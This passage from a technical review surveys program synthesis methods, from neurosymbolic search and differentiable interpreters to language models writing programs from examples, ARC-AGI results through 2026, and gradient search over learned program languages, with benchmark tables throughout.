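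| Enumeration | 0.221 | 0.863 | 0.857 |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 0.281 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.338 | 0.857 | 0.729 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.181 | 0.868 | 0.853 |
| NEAR, A* | 0.369 | 0.885 | 0.918 |
| NEAR, branch and bound | 0.446 | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| Recurrent network | 0.481 | 0.964 | 0.950 |

On sniffing, enumeration had a higher accuracy than NEAR with branch and bound, 85.1% against 82.9%, but only half the F1 score. A program can be accurate on an uncommon behaviour by rarely reporting it, but the cases it misses lower its F1 score.

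One easy-to-follow program reports a sniff if the mice are close together or if their accelerations are similar. It was 87% accurate, compared with 89% for the recurrent network. But readability and performance often conflict. When Shah and colleagues penalized structural complexity eight times as heavily as usual, the search returned a very short program that detects sniffing from the mice's positions in the cage, with an F1 of 0.22. A program with eight levels of nesting reached 0.46 but is considerably harder to interpret.

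NEAR's search can also work without behaviour labels. *Unsupervised Learning of Neurosymbolic Encoders* (2021) uses it to find programs that sort sequences into categories that the programs define. These categories change as the programs improve, so the search has to recompute scores from earlier rounds.

### Relaxing the grammar

Cui and Zhu (2021), in *Differentiable Synthesis of Program Architectures*, moved part of the structural search back to gradient descent. Their system, dPads, puts a softmax over the grammar rules that could fill each gap in a program. It runs every program up to a certain depth as one weighted blend and trains the rule weights together with the programs' parameters.

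Two techniques keep the blend from quickly becoming too large. The first is to let different partial programs share the same gaps. If an addition and a conditional both need a second argument, they use the same set of options for it. With K rules that each leave up to m gaps, sharing reduces the size at depth D from the order of (K × m)^(D+1) to m^(D+1). For ten rules, three gaps per rule and a depth of four, the size falls from about 24 million to 243. The second is to build the blend in stages. dPads expands it by two levels, puts neural networks in the remaining gaps, trains it, keeps the two best rules for each gap and expands again.

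Even then, the largest weights don't reliably show which rules to keep. Because programs share parts, a rule that does badly alone can get a high weight for helping the blend. dPads therefore ends with a NEAR-style search through the surviving options and retrains the blend after each choice. When it instead kept only the top rule each time, without searching, the F1 score fell from 0.458 to 0.272 on sniffing and from 0.945 to 0.808 on basketball. Logic gate networks have the same discretization problem when choosing gates.

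Cui and Zhu ran NEAR on the same data and on a set of human poses in ten classes. The table gives F1 scores, with search times in minutes in brackets.

| Method | Mice | Flies | Basketball | Poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR, A* | 0.286 (165) | 0.828 (244) | 0.940 (553) | 0.312 (210) |
| NEAR, branch and bound | 0.323 (463) | 0.822 (466) | 0.793 (513) | 0.314 (848) |
| dPads | 0.458 (148) | 0.887 (348) | 0.945 (175) | 0.337 (163) |
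| Recurrent network | 0.481 | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.414 |

dPads's advantage in accuracy is less certain than the table suggests. On mice, Shah and colleagues reported 0.446 for NEAR with branch and bound, almost as high as dPads. They also reported a higher score for NEAR on flies than this comparison did. The time saved on basketball is clearer evidence, because dPads found the same program structure as NEAR with A* in less than a third of the time.

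Relaxed grammars have since spread to reinforcement learning. *DiPRL* (2026) builds on a system whose final policy may still combine several programs. It adds a penalty on the uncertainty of the structural weights, which pushes training towards a single program.

### Bounds that guarantee the best program

NEAR's score is a true lower limit only if the networks can represent every possible completion and training finds their best weights. *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani, 2024) points out that neither condition usually holds, so NEAR may discard the best program. It replaces the trained networks with bounds from abstract interpretation, a technique that runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values.

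Their introductory example is the program "report a sniff if the distance is at most c", with c between 0 and 100. The training data consist of two frames, one at distance 101 without a sniff and one at distance 65 with a sniff. The search computes what each range of c implies for both frames.

| Range of c | Frame at 101 | Frame at 65 | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | Right | Uncertain | 50–100% |
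| 0 to 50 | Right | Wrong | 50% |
| 50 to 100 | Right | Uncertain | 50–100% |
| 50 to 75 | Right | Uncertain | 50–100% |
| 75 to 100 | Right | Right | 100% |

The search splits the full range in half and continues with the half that has the higher upper bound. After splitting that half again, it can stop, because every c from 75 to 100 is perfect. It never has to test an individual value between 0 and 50. The same method applies to missing code. If a gap could contain any expression, the search gives the gap an unlimited range and calculates what is still certain about the output.

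The bounds also work for objectives that gradient descent can't optimise directly. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × TP / (TP + FP + P),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false ones, and P the number of true cases in the data. A tiny change in c usually changes no detection at all, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. At the few points where a detection does change, the score jumps. Bounds need no slope, only the smallest and largest possible counts.

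Suppose ten frames contain a sniff, and for some range of programs TP lies between 4 and 8 and FP between 2 and 6. F1 rises with TP and falls with FP, so its lower bound is 8 / (4 + 6 + 10) = 0.4 and its upper bound is 16 / (8 + 2 + 10) = 0.8. If the search has already found a program with an F1 of 0.85, it can skip every program in the range. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately would give an upper bound of 16 / (4 + 2 + 10) = 1, which can't rule out any programs. Mell and colleagues found such loose bounds useless in practice.

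An objective like F1 is often better than requiring a program to fit every example, because the program's neural networks make mistakes. If a network misreads one digit, even the correct addition program gives a wrong sum, and a strict search would reject that program. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) handles this by distinguishing a program's actual output from the output it would give if all its networks were right.

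On 100 mouse sequences, Mell and colleagues' search found a program for detecting sniffing with an F1 of 0.53 within ten minutes and proved it optimal. Breadth-first search, which ignores the bounds when choosing what to expand, had reached 0.50 by then and couldn't rule out a perfect program. An SMT solver was competitive only for three or four sequences.

These results are limited in scope. Mell and colleagues excluded conditionals from the mouse programs, and "optimal" refers to F1 on the 100 training sequences, so the 0.53 isn't comparable with NEAR's test scores. In a second language, for queries about the movement of mice and vehicles, the search finished three of 17 tasks within ten minutes, and all three had a program with a perfect score. On the other 14, the upper bound on the score was still 1.00. The method searches for a program's structure and constants, but it doesn't train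 neural networks, and those that track the animals are already trained. Halving the range of each of 1,000 network weights once would create 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so gradient descent remains the practical choice for training networks.

### What it costs to run the interpreter

A structural search may train thousands of candidate programs, so the time per candidate matters. There are two standard ways to get gradients for a program's constants. One is to compile each program into its own differentiable function, which runs fast but takes time to build. The other is to use a single differentiable interpreter that takes every program as data, which avoids compiling each one.

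In *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere*, Sheneman (2026) built an interpreter of the second kind for a subset of the language Scheme, to fit the constants in programs that a language model generates. Unlike TERPRET, it runs only the branch that a program takes, so its gradients are exact for that run but carry no information about the other branch. In "if x > c then a × x, else b", the constant c gets no gradient because it affects only which branch runs.

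In *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program*, Sheneman (2026) then measured what takes up this interpreter's running time. The five test programs ranged from a short formula to an 80-step Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Representing values and walking through the program took 85% to 90% of the time needed to compute an output, while arithmetic took about 1% or less. The interpreter, written in Python, stored every value, even symbols and memory addresses, as a small array with a type label. One run of the Kalman filter created about 273,000 such arrays.

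Sheneman's replacement, the Native Differentiable Virtual Machine (NDVM), stores numbers in arrays that carry gradients and everything else as ordinary machine data. It computed the output of the short formula 37 times faster and that of the Kalman filter 10,821 times faster. Most of this speedup came from no longer running in Python. The new representation alone was four to five times faster than the old one in Python. In compiled C++, it was at most 1.8 times faster, and it was slower on the three smallest programs.

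The new representation is more useful for trying many sets of constants at once. NDVM goes through the program once and does the arithmetic for all the sets together. With 256 sets, the running time per set for the Kalman filter fell by a factor of about 60, or about 21 when an ordinary PyTorch optimiser controlled the training.

To test the effect on a search, Sheneman gave both interpreters 15 minutes to recover a damped oscillation from noisy data, using the same 247 programs, which a language model had written in advance. NDVM completed 42,289 fits and the old interpreter completed 1,778. NDVM took 12 seconds to find a program that explained 90% of the variation in held-out data, while the old interpreter took 288 seconds. The gain would be smaller if a language model wrote programs during the search, because writing a program can take longer than fitting it.

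Compiling each program is still faster overall when the search trains it for enough steps. JAX, a standard compiler for differentiable code, took about 35 milliseconds to compile the short formula, then ran each training step about 12 times faster than NDVM and overtook it after 229 steps. For the Kalman filter, compilation took 3.4 seconds and each step was only slightly faster, so JAX needed about 42,000 steps to overtake NDVM. Compilation also saves time when enough candidates share a structure and differ only in their constants. In Sheneman's test, this required about 80 candidates per structure.

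NDVM also loses much of its advantage when different sets of constants lead to different branches, and it can't run programs that overwrite stored values. Its measurements don't apply to every differentiable interpreter. A relaxed interpreter like TERPRET's does extra arithmetic for every blended choice, and a program that calls a large image network spends much of its time running that network. In both cases, reducing the overhead of representing values would save a smaller share of the time.

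## Language models that write programs from examples

HOUDINI and NEAR find a program's structure by searching through a grammar. A large language model can propose structures instead, because its training text includes a lot of human-written code. Given a few input-output pairs, it writes complete programs in an ordinary language such as Python, and running them shows which ones fit the pairs.

### Sampling, running and revising

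The system gives a language model the example pairs in a prompt and has it generate many different programs. It runs each program on the example inputs, discards any that produce a wrong output, and returns one of the rest. Many systems also give the model a failed program, along with its wrong output or error message, and prompt it for a corrected version.

For a program ρ and pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), this amounts to

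P(ρ | pairs) ∝ P(ρ) if ρ(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, and 0 otherwise.

The prior P(ρ) comes from the model's training, and running each program on the examples shows whether it fits them. As in HOUDINI, every candidate is a specific program. Repeated sampling helps in the same way as random restarts. If 1% of samples are correct, a batch of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one correct program.

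A language model's prior can contain facts that the examples don't. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, show a task whose examples turn NY into New York, CA into California and AK into Alaska. The generated program's table also turns AL into Alabama, which no learner could infer from those pairs alone. By contrast, gradient descent in TERPRET starts from random scores, and its only prior knowledge is the set of instructions and whatever structure the designers fixed.

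### Lists, text editing and drawings

Li and Ellis tested whether language models could handle three classic kinds of task without any description in English. The models of 2024 did poorly with prompting alone. Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of task, helped a great deal, but it needed a large collection of programs with matching inputs and outputs, and no such collection existed.

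To create training data, the researchers started from a small set of problems, such as 50 about lists or 200 drawings, and had a language model write similar programs and inputs for them. A Python interpreter ran the programs to produce the outputs, so every output was correct for its program, even if the program was pointless. DeepSeekCoder, an open model already trained on code, then learned to predict each program from its inputs and outputs.

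On lists of numbers, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 and the best symbolic search methods in the comparison. It also solved every list-to-list problem in the benchmark of λ², the synthesizer that outperformed gradient descent on Feser and colleagues' tasks. Li and Ellis warn that many of those problems were probably in the model's original training data.

The text-editing tasks resemble those that FlashFill handles in Excel. The table shows how often the returned program was correct on all the held-out inputs and how often a correct program was among the candidates.

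| System | Returned program right | Right program among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| FlashFill | 33% | – |
| FlashFill++ | – | about 100% |
| Fine-tuned model, 33 billion parameters | 82% | 88% |

In the remaining 6% of tasks, the model wrote a correct program, but the system returned a different one that also fit the examples. The system picks at random among the programs that fit, so a ranking method like those used for Excel might correct some of these errors.

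The drawing tasks use LOGO, a language whose programs move a pen across a page. The model has to recover the program from the picture, which it receives as a text grid where the digits 0 to 9 represent brightness. It solved 90% of the test drawings, more than earlier systems that received a description in words as well as the picture.

The fine-tuned model almost never wrote a correct program on the first try. It needed tens or hundreds of samples. This took a few minutes per task on one graphics processor, while Gulwani's original algorithm took less than a tenth of a second. Still, even a few thousand samples are very few compared with the number of possible Python programs.

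Li and Ellis also looked at what made a task hard. Difficulty depended little on the length of the program or on how common it was in the training data. The best predictor was the probability that the model assigned to the correct program after reading the examples. This is nearly guaranteed, because a program with probability q takes about 1/q samples to appear. The other two results are more informative. Common programs would have been the easiest if the model had ignored the examples and guessed typical programs, so the weak effect of commonness suggests that the model used the examples.

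### Tasks unlike the training data

Accuracy was lower when the test tasks came from a different source than the training tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 76% of a hard set of text-editing tasks after fine-tuning on other tasks from that set, but 59% after fine-tuning on an easier set. A model trained on clean computer drawings mostly wrote programs that didn't fit a hand-drawn picture, though a few of its samples were reasonable.

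Li and Ellis then adapted the model to new tasks without giving it their programs. They added sampled programs that fitted a task's examples to the starting set, generated new training data from the larger set and fine-tuned the model again. This raised accuracy by about ten percentage points or more in each domain. It roughly tripled the number of long LOGO programs solved by a model trained on programs of at most 12 lines. The method depends on the model solving some tasks early on, and it still failed on drawings unlike any that the first model could solve.

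*Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025) applies language models to sound laws, the regular changes that turn the words of an older language into those of its descendant. It starts from the same limitation, citing Li and Ellis for the point that fine-tuning helps as long as training and test data overlap. Both works study models that are now old, and the clearest record of progress since then comes from a set of puzzles.

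### Rules on coloured grids

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle is a programming-by-example problem with its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to drop every shape until it lands on something, or to keep only the largest shape.

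A solver can write a program for the rule or predict the new grid directly, the two options that Devlin and colleagues compared on spreadsheet tasks. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained a model for each. The models had the same architecture and learned from the same problems, which were generated by varying Python programs that solve known puzzles, but they solved different puzzles. Writing programs worked better for exact calculations and rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for vaguer perceptual judgements. Together, the models came close to human performance on the original puzzles.

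*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' technical report, describes the same pattern in competition entries. The best entries that only wrote programs or only predicted output grids directly scored around 40%, and all the top entries did both. Programs have the practical advantage that software can check them against the given pairs before using them, which isn't possible with a directly predicted grid.

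Early program-writing systems needed many samples. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had a language model generate and refine thousands of candidate programs per puzzle and scored 43.0% at a cost of $40,000. That December, Jeremy Berman used evolutionary search over model-written Python programs and scored 53.6% at a cost of $2,900. Both figures appear in the leaderboard reproduced in Hacker News' *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*.

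### Scores and costs in 2026

ARC-AGI now has three versions. The second has harder grid puzzles, and the third replaces the grids with small games. The next table gives results from ARC Prize's *Results* as of late November 2026. The last column adds scores for the games under a more uniform test setup, from ARC Prize's September report on GPT-6 Astra and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

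| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, as listed | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% | – |

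The grid puzzles are nearly solved, but the scores count correct output grids, so they don't show whether a model wrote a program or predicted the grid directly.

Better evidence about writing programs comes from ARC Prize's annual contest, where systems run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%.

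*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. The entry runs a compressed open model as several independent agents, each of which writes and tests programs in its own workspace. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids. The run took up to twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so the score doesn't show how much program-writing contributes on its own.

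The price of reaching the same score has fallen quickly. In late 2025, a score of 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 cost $2.20 per puzzle and 54% cost about $30, according to a copy of ARC Prize's analysis on Longterm Wiki (2025). In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72% on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.74 per puzzle and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $2.33, according to test results quoted in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* on Hacker News.

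Much cheaper methods exist, but they are less accurate. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built a symbolic search with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, in 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Its prior is a set of hand-designed pattern detectors, so it too draws on more than the example pairs. Gradient descent can also be cheap if it doesn't have to produce a program. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch to predict grids in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

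### Working out the rules of a game

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays a game without being told the rules or the goal. After each move it sees a new 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours. The score compares the agent's number of moves with a human baseline. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as people do.

In the games, the agent chooses its own examples by deciding what to try next, and it sees the result of every move rather than only a final answer, so the task is no longer programming by example in the usual sense. Choosing examples is evidently a separate skill, since Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solve about 80% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the examples are given, but score under 6% on the games.

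Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used software that has a language model decide which parts of the grid are objects and write the game's rules as an executable program. The software tests the program against all the moves so far, revises it when a prediction fails, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with this software, without any change to the model's weights.

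That comparison is the strongest evidence here that writing programs helps, but the test made high scores easier to get. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The software also does several things besides writing programs, and they would need to switch off only the program-writing to measure its effect.

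GPT-6 Astra does something similar without specialised software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. In the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, it scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098. In a second setup, which preserves its internal reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817. Much of the difference between the last two columns of the table therefore comes from memory rather than skill at finding rules.

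### Programs that call vision models

ARC-AGI represents colours as exact numbers, but a program that works on photographs needs functions to recognise what is in them. A language model can write calls to pretrained vision models for this. VisProg and ViperGPT, two systems from 2023, established the approach. Their input is a question or instruction in English, so they don't infer a program from input-output pairs. To answer "Are there enough chairs for everyone?", they might write a program that detects the people and the chairs and compares the two counts.

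Errors can come from the program or from the vision models, and running the program exposes only some of them. A misspelled function name stops the program with an error message, which the language model can use to correct the name. If the detector misses a chair behind a table, the program runs normally and returns the wrong answer. Comparing the output with a known answer would show that something went wrong, but not which part failed. The language model might then change a correct program until it compensates for the detector's mistake.

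The recognition functions can also be trained on final answers, but this makes reasoning shortcuts possible again. A function called `is_pedestrian` could respond to red lights, as in Marconato and colleagues' driving example.

### Whether gradients are still needed

There is now little reason to search for a program's structure by gradient descent when the examples are clean and symbolic. Constraint solvers and enumeration already did better on most of the TERPRET and list-processing tasks, and language models now cover a far larger range of programs. The case against gradient descent is less clear when the data are noisy, when part of the program has to be trained, or when people have never written code of the required kind.

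When data are noisy, requiring a program to fit every example can reject the right one. Mell and colleagues avoided this problem by optimising a score instead. If a network reads 90% of digits correctly and any misreading spoils the sum, the right program for adding two digits gets 81% of examples right and has only a 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 12% chance of fitting all of ten examples. Scoring programs by the share of examples they fit solves much of this problem without gradients. High scores on ARC-AGI don't show whether a method can handle this problem, because the grids contain no misread cells and, as R&D World notes, the games are bounded and deterministic.

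There is a stronger reason to keep gradients when a program contains trainable parts, but training them doesn't necessarily require a blended interpreter. In Gaunt and colleagues' digit grids, the labels run from 0 to 18, so a language model might guess that the program adds two digits. A two-by-two grid has only six pairs of cells, so one could write a definite program for each pair, train a digit network through each program, and keep the program that best predicts new sums. HOUDINI uses the same method but gets its candidate programs from a different source. Sheneman's experiments divided the work in the same way, with numerical constants as the trainable parts.

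Blending could still save time if there were thousands of plausible structures and each needed a long training run. The experiments so far give little support for this. Neural TerpreT rarely found its loop, even with image networks that could already recognize the symbols. A fair test would give both methods the same untrained network and the same computing budget, and use a task whose program isn't common in human code.

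Whether a language model is worth the cost depends on how often the program will run. Spending a few dollars on one is reasonable for a program that a company will use a million times, because the finished Python code runs without the model. A language model is a poor choice for reformatting one spreadsheet column, which FlashFill does almost instantly on a laptop. Li and Ellis make the same point about their own models and suggest trying much smaller networks.

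Performance in unfamiliar domains is harder to judge. The drop from 76% to 59% in 2024 suggested that language models depend on having trained on similar tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success with new games suggests that the newest models depend on this much less. But the games use only basic concepts that people already share, and their rules are short enough to describe in words.

Petersen and colleagues' digit classifier, a circuit with hundreds of thousands of gates, has no counterpart in human code, so sampling a complete circuit like it from a language model would not work. Gradient descent, by contrast, can adjust all the gates together. A language model could still help by writing the training code, since an agent that can run Python can also run gradient descent.

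## Learned programming languages and gradient search at test time

In most of the systems so far, people chose the language in which the learner writes its programs. Feser and colleagues showed how much that choice matters. A network can instead learn its own language from many training tasks. For each new task, gradient descent then adjusts a program in that language until it fits the example pairs.

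### A program as a vector

In *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024) represent a program as a vector (a list of numbers). Their Latent Program Network uses an encoder to turn each example pair into a vector, then averages these vectors to get a first guess at the program. A decoder takes this average and a new input and predicts the output. The decoder acts as an interpreter, but what each vector does is learned in training, and people can't read the program.

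The decoder can also run the vector on the given pairs, which shows whether the guess fits them. If it doesn't, the system changes the vector z in small steps that increase

Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

the total log-probability of the correct outputs. The weights of both networks stay fixed. As a toy version, suppose z is a single number and the decoder has learned to output x + z. The pairs are 2 → 5 and 4 → 7, and the encoder guesses z = 2.5. With squared error, the loss is 2(z − 3)², and its slope at 2.5 is −2. A step size of 0.1 moves z to 2.7 and then to 2.82, on its way to 3. In this space, "add 2.7" is a program halfway to somewhere useful, whereas there was nothing between ADD and MULTIPLY.

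During training, Macfarlane and Bonnet leave out one pair at a time, build the vector from the other pairs, and compute the loss on the pair left out. Otherwise, the encoder could store the output to be predicted in the vector instead of encoding the rule.

One experiment tested the search on a simple task. Each input is a black 10 × 10 grid with one blue cell, and the program pastes a particular 4 × 4 pattern at that cell. The encoder's guess alone was right in 3.2% of cases, and 100 gradient steps raised this to 67.5%. When each training step also included one gradient step on the vector, the final accuracy was 99.5%, because training had shaped the space so that following the gradient led to better programs. With the same network, trying 250 random vectors around the guess reached only 10.2%. The search also depended on starting from the encoder's guess rather than a random vector.

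The search helped most with unfamiliar patterns. After training on patterns with half their cells coloured, the network got no fully coloured patterns right without search and 88% right with it. An ordinary network that reads the pairs and predicts the output directly got none right. Macfarlane and Bonnet also tried test-time training, which adjusts all the weights of that ordinary network to fit the new task's pairs, but its accuracy never exceeded 2%.

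Averaging the vectors also makes accuracy depend less on the number of pairs. In a single run with seven pairs per training task, the ordinary network scored 78% when tested with seven pairs and 0% with three or eleven. The Latent Program Network with search scored between 88% and 94% with one to 19 pairs. Test-time training did not reach similar accuracy until around eleven pairs, more than a user of programming by example would normally supply.

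### Results on ARC-AGI

Macfarlane and Bonnet then trained a network with 178 million weights on newly generated examples of the rules in ARC-AGI's training puzzles. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved within two guesses, both for puzzles of the same kinds as in training and for the evaluation set, which uses other rules. The results with the least computation use no search.

| Operations per puzzle | Latent Program Network, familiar kinds | Test-time training, familiar kinds | Latent Program Network, evaluation set | Test-time training, evaluation set |
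|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 68.75 | 45.75 | 7.75 | 5.85 |
| 2 × 10¹² | 75.95 | 51.75 | 10.25 | 7.35 |
| 2 × 10¹³ | 80.00 | 58.50 | 15.25 | 13.50 |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 76.25 | 58.75 | 15.50 | 16.00 |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ | 78.50 | 57.00 | 15.50 | 15.25 |

Search doubled the score on the evaluation set, but nearly all of the gain came from the first hundredfold increase in computation. Test-time training then caught up with search. The two methods solved partly different puzzles, and together they solved 22%. Macfarlane and Bonnet attribute the plateau to the limited variety of programs in training. A score of 15.5% is far below the 98.5% of today's best language models, though this network started from random weights and was trained only on grids.

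These scores do not measure perception, because the network receives each cell's colour as one of ten symbols.

### A vocabulary of learned instructions

When a program is a single vector, the decoder does the same amount of computation however complicated the rule is, and there is no obvious way to combine parts of two vectors into a third program. Macfarlane and colleagues address both problems with the Neural Language Interpreter, which represents a program as a sequence of tokens from a codebook of 512. Each token works like an instruction, but its meaning is learned entirely in training.

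The encoder again processes each pair separately and averages the results, but now produces one embedding for each position in the program. A softmax turns each embedding into weights over the 512 tokens. During training, the model samples from these weights with Gumbel-softmax. The temperature falls from 8 to 0.5, so each position is a broad blend of tokens at first and close to a single token later. The loss is still leave-one-out.

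The interpreter then applies the tokens in order:

1. A network takes the current sequence and the next token, and predicts a new sequence as a probability for every symbol at every place.
2. Gumbel-softmax makes these probabilities sharper. Its temperature falls from 2 to 0.5 during training.
3. If the position has weight w on a special skip token, the interpreter keeps a share w of the old sequence and takes 1 − w of the new one.
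4. The result is the current sequence for the next token.

The same network carries out every step, so a program can have more steps than any program in training. The skip token also lets a program with ten positions have fewer than ten effective steps. The intermediate states are marginals, one for each place in the sequence, like those in TERPRET's registers. Gaunt and colleagues wrote down what each instruction does to a marginal, while here a network has to learn it.

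A small penalty encourages the encoder to reuse tokens. It estimates how many different tokens a batch of programs uses by adding up each token's probability of appearing at least once. If two one-token programs both have weight 0.9 on token A and 0.1 on token B, the estimate is (1 − 0.1²) + (1 − 0.9²) = 1.18. If one program's weights are swapped, the estimate is 0.91 + 0.91 = 1.82. The penalty has to stay small because a language with only one token would minimise it.

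For a new task, the system adds random noise to the encoder's embeddings to get many starting points, usually 1,024. It runs 100 gradient steps from each one, lowering the temperature along the way. Macfarlane and colleagues run the final blend without discretizing it, to avoid a mismatch between search and execution, so the answer can come from a program that is nearly but not fully discrete.

### Composing a shift by eight

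In one test, programs shift sequences of 20 symbols to the left, and symbols that fall off the left end reappear on the right. Training covered shifts of one to five places. The network learned token 231 for a shift of one and token 476 for a shift of two, though it could have used a separate token for each of the five shifts.

| Shift | Program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 231 |
| 2 | 231 231 |
| 3 | 231 231 231 |
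| 4 | 231 476 231 |
| 5 | 231 476 476 |
| 8 (not in training) | 231 231 231 231 476 476 |

For the unseen shift by eight, gradient search found a program with four single shifts and two double shifts (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8). Four copies of 476, a double shift, would have been shorter, but the search optimizes only for correct outputs and doesn't favor shorter programs.

Macfarlane and colleagues ran three tests outside the training distribution. In the first, they trained on shifts by one to five and tested on shifts by six to ten. In the second, they trained only on shifts by seven, eight and nine and tested on shifts by one, two and three. In the third, they trained on more than 20 single operations, such as reversing a sequence or adding 2 to every item, and tested on combinations of them. The table gives the share of correct answers.

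| Method | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, direct prediction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Latent Program Network, gradient search | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Neural Language Interpreter, no search | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Neural Language Interpreter, sampled programs | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Neural Language Interpreter, gradient search | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

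The best score by any competing method on the three tests was 0.29. All the methods scored at least 0.95 on the kinds of programs they had trained on, so testing only on those programs would not have shown the difference.

A system with one token for each training shift could score perfectly on shorter shifts without having learned any smaller operation, though Macfarlane and colleagues take the perfect score as evidence that their system extracted a small operation from larger ones. The shifts wrap around, so on a sequence of 20 symbols, three shifts by seven make 21 places, which is the same as a shift by one. Shifts by two and three are similarly 7 + 7 + 8 and 7 + 8 + 8. Looking at the tokens, as in the table for longer shifts, would show whether the system had learned a smaller operation.

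### Which parts are necessary

Without gradient search, the Neural Language Interpreter did no better than the other systems. Its encoder had learned to produce programs for familiar tasks but produced the wrong ones for new tasks, even though its vocabulary contained the instructions for the right ones. Accuracy on the combinations rose steadily with the number of starting points and gradient steps.

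Macfarlane and colleagues also removed parts of the design one at a time. The full system averaged 97% on unfamiliar programs.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No repeated execution, one step per token | 1–5% |
| No discrete tokens in the program | 1–5% |
| No discrete symbols between steps | 1–5% |
| No Gumbel sampling in the interpreter | 5% |
| No skip token | 24% |
| No Gumbel sampling in the encoder | 76% |

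The most interesting of these results is that the states between steps need to be discrete symbols. If a state can be any list of numbers, the network can encode it in a way that only the next step in that particular program can decode. Requiring a sequence of ordinary symbols restricts the intermediate states without labelling them. Every token then receives and returns the same kind of data, so tokens learned in one order can work in another.

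Removing the penalty on new tokens caused a small drop in performance on shorter shifts and made no difference on longer ones. The temperature schedule mattered much more. When the temperature fell within the first 1,000 of 100,000 training steps, the system couldn't solve even the training shifts. When it fell over 5,000 steps, the system solved 41% of them, and with 10,000 or more it solved all of them.

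### Comparison with systems trained on true programs

Shifts are a very narrow set of programs. DeepCoder is a larger benchmark of short programs on lists of integers. A program might sort the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, add 1 to every item, keep the items above 3 and return their sum, 15. Macfarlane and colleagues used a version with five tests of recombination, such as writing five-line programs after training on programs of one to four lines.

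In the comparison, ExeDec, Latent Programmer and a Transformer trained on the true programs as well as the examples. The Neural Language Interpreter and the Latent Program Network trained only on inputs and outputs, with 11.6 million tasks instead of the original 60 million. Both clearly beat Latent Programmer and the Transformer and were competitive with ExeDec, which learns from the true breakdowns how to split a task into steps.

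The Neural Language Interpreter did better than the Latent Program Network on longer programs and new mixtures of operations, but worse when familiar kinds of operation came in a new order or an operation had to do something new. So representing a program as a sequence of tokens isn't better for every kind of generalisation, and the near-perfect scores on the shift tests don't carry over to list programs in general.

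### What has changed since 2016

TERPRET started each search from random scores. The newer systems train on millions of example sets before attempting a task, so their search starts from an encoder's prediction and moves through a space in which small changes to a program tend to make small changes to its output. The pattern task provides the clearest evidence that both the starting point and the space help.

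Gradient search can also start from code written by a person. *Gradient-Based Program Repair* (2025) translates a faulty program into a neural network with the same inputs and outputs, then uses gradient descent to correct the network's behaviour.

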